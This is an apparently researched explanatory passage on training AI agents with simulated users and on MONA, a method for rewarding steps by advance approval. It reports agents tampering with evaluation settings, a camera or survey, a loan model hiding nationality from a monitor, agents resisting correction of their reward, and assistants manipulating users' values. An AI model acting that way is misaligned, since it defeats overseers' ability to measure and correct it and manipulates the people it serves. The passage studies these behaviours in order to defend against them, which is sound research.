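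*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people and found that the simulated users gave uniformly more positive feedback than the people did. More capable models were not reliably more realistic simulators. In an experiment in *LOGIGEN* (2026), an agent's reward rose while its real ability fell, because it had adapted to the habits of one simulated user. More varied replies from the simulated user reduced the problem.

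The simulator also has to predict whether advice changes what people do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss a donation with an AI or another person, or get no advice. Participants found the AI more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but donations did not differ between the groups. A simulation in which convincing advice changed donations would have shown an effect that the AI didn't have.

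Even a good simulation may not help an evaluator who already judges well. *Augur* (2026) describes a preregistered test in which models judged 50 decisions with and without a simulation of how people would react. With the simulation, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 46% to 66%, but a Claude Opus model's fell from 84% to 80%. Overall, the results did not meet the standard the researchers had set in advance for concluding that simulation helps.

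Liang and colleagues acknowledge that they trained chatbots only for narrow tasks. They add that people with different preferences and risk tolerances may value the same outcome differently, and suggest tailoring the simulation to each user.

### Adding real outcomes

Developers can correct a simulator by sometimes checking it against reality. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) describes a system in which a language model predicts the results of machine-learning experiments. The system runs a few of the proposals with the best predicted results and adds the actual results to the records that the model reads. Those proposals are a sensible place to look for errors, because training pushes towards whatever the simulator overrates.

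A related method, WMRL, uses predicted results as rewards and rescales them at every training step to fit real results. The rescaling never changes the order of the predictions, so it can correct predictions that are generally too high, but not cases where the simulator ranks a bad experiment above a good one.

Other researchers use only real feedback. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) treats the user's next message as hindsight. If the message points out a mistake, training makes the words that led to the mistake less likely. This feedback takes no extra work to collect, but it arrives too early to reveal many false claims, since a customer who still believes the TV has 8K will probably thank the chatbot. *ReLiveGym* (2026) uses longer delays by replaying weeks of real events. After each simulated day, an agent can receive a record of its past commitments and how they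 turned out, which it keeps as notes.

In *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026) trained a model on consequences that took weeks to appear. In their simulation, a model buys fruit and vegetables for a wholesaler for 90 days. If restaurants receive less than they ordered, they order less in later weeks. Fixed rules calculate these effects, so the outcome doesn't depend on a language model's guess.

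Leading models often failed to act on what they had noticed. In 323 simulated quarters, they connected falling orders with their own short deliveries 69 times, but protected all their restaurant customers from further shortages within three days only 12 times. Bansal and colleagues then trained Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, by having it continue from saved points in other models' runs. On a business it had not seen before, the trained model went back on protecting customers 1.0 times per quarter, down from 5.8 before training. The share of quarters with losses above $10,000 fell from 25% to 8%.

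Average profit rose by $1,489, but the standard error was $1,133, so the increase could be due to chance. The trained model still lost $4,495 per quarter. It protected customers more consistently, which exposed another weakness, that it kept too little stock and had to buy expensive emergency supplies.

Judging the model by its final results also rewards it for making the last day's accounts look good. It could fill the warehouse with food that will spoil, or neglect customers whose orders will fall only after the quarter ends. The simulation therefore writes off stock that is unlikely to sell in time and deducts the expected cost of lost orders.

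## MONA: approval given before the outcome, for plans that could alter their own evaluation

Outside a simulation, an AI agent that carries out a plan may be able to change the records, the way people measure success, or the evaluator's opinion, as well as make the last day's accounts look good. If its reward depends on how the plan looks afterwards, any of these changes can earn it as much reward as success. OpenAI has reported that some of its agents changed evaluation settings in July 2026.

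Suppose the bakery's owner lets an agent run the shop for a year and rewards it according to a customer survey at the end. The agent can run the shop well, or it can tamper with the survey early and neglect the customers.

| Plan | True value | Value according to the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Run the shop well | 1 | 1 |
| Spoil the survey | −1 | 3 |

An owner who judges by the survey prefers the harmful plan. The owner could audit the survey, but the audit has to be good. If it exposes the tampering with probability c, and the owner then gives the plan its true value, the plan's expected rating is

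3(1 − c) − c = 3 − 4c.

This is lower than the honest plan's rating of 1 only if c is above 50%. If the spoiled survey showed 9 instead of 3, the audit would have to succeed more than 80% of the time.

### Rating each step in advance

In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), which is meant to work even if nobody can detect the tampering. An overseer rates each step by how useful it seems likely to be, and training never rewards or penalizes that step for later results.

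Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action at step i with the highest expected value of

r(i) + γr(i+1) + γ²r(i+2) + … up to the last step,

where r(i) is the reward for step i and γ is a discount factor. MONA favours the action with the highest value of

r(i) + A(i),

where A(i) is the overseer's estimate of how much the step improves future prospects. The overseer can think as far ahead as they like but must not use what actually happens later.

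In the bakery, spoiling the survey brings no immediate reward, but ordinary training credits it with the reward of 3 at the end of the year. Under MONA, its only reward is the owner's approval, and an owner who sees no use in it will rate it below a step that prepares the shop for customers. This holds even if the owner doesn't recognize the step as tampering, as long as they don't mistake it for something useful.

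Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent can gain by influencing its current situation, reward and approval, but not by influencing anything later. An ordinary agent can also gain by influencing every later reward. The theorem still allows a MONA agent to gain by persuading the overseer to approve the current step. It also covers only what training rewards, so an agent might still discover a way to tamper by chance, or might have picked up the tendency elsewhere.

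### The experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings. Both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier steps.

In the first setting, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. Another model rated the tests for correctness, but not for how thoroughly they covered the problem. Ordinary training produced high measured rewards, but code that did badly on a separate set of good tests. MONA produced better code despite lower measured rewards. The researchers had told the model to program badly, to leave room for improvement during training.

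In the second experiment, a model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to lend from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time, while comparing income with expenses predicted it 70% of the time. With 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The model trained with MONA scored about that much. The model trained the ordinary way scored higher, although a monitor found almost no mention of nationality. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, the ordinary model's performance fell sharply and the MONA model's did not. So the ordinary model's decisions depended on information it was supposed to have removed.

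In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalizing them. The results were much the same, so the penalty was probably not what taught the model to conceal the information.

The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a grid game in which an agent should push one box into a hole while a camera watches. The agent can earn extra reward by interfering with the camera. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives figures from the original project's published data. After ordinary training, the agent tampered with the camera in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%. After MONA training, the figures were 0.0% and 99.9%. An agent that had tampered every time before MONA training also stopped doing so afterwards.

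The researchers designed these settings to make tampering easy to study, and the two language model tasks had only two steps each. They also tried an auction, expecting ordinary training to teach two agents to collude. The agents never settled on collusion, so the researchers couldn't use the auction to test whether MONA prevents it.

### What the overseer may look at

MONA loses its protection if the approval depends on results. In another version of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had a separate, unchanging model make the decision, and used the result to rate the rewritten application. The agent again learned to pass on the applicant's nationality, even though each step was still trained separately.

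They list six ways to produce the approval, roughly from safest to least safe:

1. The overseer predicts whether the step would help them finish the task themselves.
2. The overseer predicts how useful the step will be if the agent continues.
3. A more powerful predictor, such as a prediction market or a research team, makes the forecast.
4. The overseer finishes the task in a simulator and looks at the result.
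5. The agent finishes the task in a simulator and the overseer looks at the result.
6. The agent finishes the task in the real world, which amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning.

They expect the second to be right in many cases, because judging a plan is usually easier than carrying it out. A prediction market is riskier because its traders may foresee that a step will lead to a high reward without asking whether the agent will deserve it. In the loan experiment, traders who noticed the hidden information would have given the rewritten application a high price, and the overseer would have approved it without knowing why.

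RLHS shows evaluators a simulated outcome, which puts it in the lower half of the list. But it addresses a problem that MONA can't solve. Falsely claiming that a TV has 8K resolution takes a single step, and an overseer who believes the claim will approve. Farquhar and colleagues would keep approval based on foresight and use other methods, such as scalable oversight, against such deception.

Developers also have to decide what counts as one step. If a step is a whole year of running the bakery, the agent can spoil the survey and benefit from it within that step. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step small enough that the overseer can judge it accurately and the agent can't do unacceptable damage within it.

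An overseer can't rate every step of a long training run, so developers would probably train a model to predict the ratings. Heath tested this in Camera Dropbox. One small model estimated the chance that a step belonged to the intended behaviour, another estimated the chance that it belonged to tampering, and approval was the first estimate minus the second. In the best run the agent never tampered, but it did what was intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained the agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original project. The absence of tampering is weak evidence that the method works, since an agent that has hardly learned the task may not have learned to tamper either.

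### Plans that the overseer can't appreciate

The idea of rewarding what looks good in advance goes back to Christiano's 2014 Arbital essay about approval-directed agents. Such an agent has no reason to manipulate its overseer's later ratings, because it compares how the same overseer would rate each action.

Suppose an overseer would normally rate action X at 0.6 and action Y at 0.7, but taking X would flatter the overseer into adding 0.2 to every rating. An agent that maximizes the rating it receives takes X, because it would receive 0.8 instead of 0.7. An approval-directed agent compares 0.6 with 0.7, or 0.8 with 0.9 if it expects the overseer to be flattered, and takes Y either way.

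Christiano also expects such agents to fail gently. If an apathetic overseer rates actions carelessly, the agent will behave half-heartedly, whereas an agent with a wrong goal might work hard against its user. Christiano's proposal lets the imagined overseer use hindsight, so MONA is stricter in that respect.

As with Christiano's chess program, the drawback is that whichever is less able, the agent or the overseer, limits the quality of the decisions. Giving the overseer more time, assistants and computing power raises this limit but doesn't remove it.

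Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would have had great difficulty learning that move, because no overseer would have approved of it in advance. Rewarding results was safe there because the rules of Go define winning exactly.

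An agent trained with MONA can outperform its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval correctly measures how well an expert would do after each step, the agent does at least as well as the expert, because it always picks the move that would work best if the expert took over afterward. If the approval instead reflected the best possible continuation, the agent would find the best plan. However, a first move gets little approval if it works only when followed by moves the expert would never make.

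Adding a brilliant plan to the bakery example shows what each kind of approval risks.

| Plan | True value | Foresight rating | Hindsight rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the shop well | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Brilliant plan that the owner doesn't understand | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Spoil the survey | −1 | 0 | 3 |

Foresight approval reliably produces a value of 1. Suppose that training on hindsight ratings discovers how to spoil the survey with probability t, and otherwise finds the brilliant plan. Its expected value is

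2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t,

which is better than 1 only if t is below one third. If the harmful plan had a true value of −100, t would have to be below about 1%. Hindsight approval is therefore the better choice where tampering is difficult or does little damage. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, because the possible harm was still limited. They proposed it for much more capable systems whose tampering people might not notice.

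Developers can also compromise by letting the agent optimize a few steps ahead. In Camera Dropbox, longer horizons generally improved performance but also made tampering more likely. When the researchers made tampering take more steps, the agent could safely look further ahead. In a real task, nobody would know how many steps the easiest form of tampering takes.

Some developers already reward individual steps for a different reason. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents that work on long tasks, explains that a single reward at the end gives less information about each step as tasks grow longer. Rewarding steps doesn't prevent tampering if later rewards still count towards earlier steps, as the ordinary agents in the MONA experiments showed. Many such methods also calculate step rewards from final results, which MONA rules out.

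Another approach keeps the reward for results but makes the agent's strategies readable. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) optimized a model's written instructions instead of changing the model. When the reward had loopholes, the optimized instructions described in plain language how to exploit them. Deleting those passages made the model behave better and preserved its legitimate gains. This could let developers keep a brilliant plan and remove a harmful one, but only if a reader can tell them apart.

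### When the plan changes what the evaluator wants

A plan can also win approval by changing the evaluator's values, without falsifying anything. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, imagine that Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. If developers have trained the assistant to maximize her future satisfaction, its best strategy may be to ease her worries about her health. Alice then eats badly and is sincerely content, though this outcome would have horrified her at the start.

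The rating then depends on which Alice gives it. In another of their examples, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories that turn him into a believer. By his original standards, each exposure is worth −100. Once he believes, each is worth +100. Three exposures are then worth:

| Standards used | Total |
|---|---|
| Bob's at the start | −300 |
| Bob's at each moment | −100 + 100 + 100 = +100 |
| Bob's at the end | +300 |

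Hindsight approval uses the last row, so it gives an agent the strongest reason to convert Bob. Asking the earlier Bob prevents this, but he can be wrong too. If he already believed in the conspiracies when he met the AI, judging it by his original standards would give it a reason to keep him believing them, and to persuade him again if he changed his mind.

The earlier self may also want something that the later self will regret. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a character also called Derek most wants to be a poet. An AI that follows his original wishes will urge him to become one and to keep going even after he finds that he hates it.

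Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a similar choice for the reward function inside an AI. If R(S, θ) is the value of situation S by standards θ, an ordinary agent at time k maximizes the sum over future times t of

R(S(t), θ(t)),

so it can gain by changing the later standards θ(t). The alternative is to judge every future situation by the present standards:

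R(S(t), θ(k)).

This removes the reward for adopting easier standards, but the agent may protect its present standards from correction. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that is meant to collect diamonds but whose initial standards mistakenly reward rocks. The agent can either visit a user who will correct the mistake or change the standards itself.

| Agent | What it does |
|---|---|
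| Maximizes the reward it will actually receive | Changes the standards to reward both, and collects both |
| Uses present standards and plans for changes to them | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Uses present standards and ignores possible changes | Accepts the correction and collects diamonds |

The third agent plans as if its standards will never change, and adopts new ones when they do. It may waste effort, for instance by moving rocks to the goal and later removing them, but it has no reason to cause or resist a correction.

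The proof assumes that the standards affect the world only through the agent's own actions. Developers can try to arrange this for a reward function in a computer, but what a person wants also affects what they do. To fulfil Derek's original ambition, the AI has to motivate him, and doing so changes what he wants.

Another option is to use the standards that the person would have had without the AI's influence. An assistant would then do what Alice would have wanted if she had never heard its reassurances, much as a counterfactual oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its forecast. Carroll and colleagues object that this gives up influence that people want, such as a tutor's or a therapist's. Somebody also has to estimate what Alice would think without the AI's influence.

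Carroll and colleagues compare eight such rules and find that each one either permits unwanted influence or is too cautious to be useful. The most cautious rule allows a plan only if every version of the person would find it at least as good as having no AI. In Bob's case, only doing nothing passes. The paper concludes that designers can't avoid deciding which kinds of influence are acceptable.

Under MONA, the overseer rates each step by her standards at the time. An assistant gains nothing by making Alice easier to please next month, because next month's approval doesn't count towards today's step. It can still gain from a single message that changes her mind before she rates that message. Her standards may also change for other reasons, and her later ratings will reflect the change whether she has learned something or someone has misled her.
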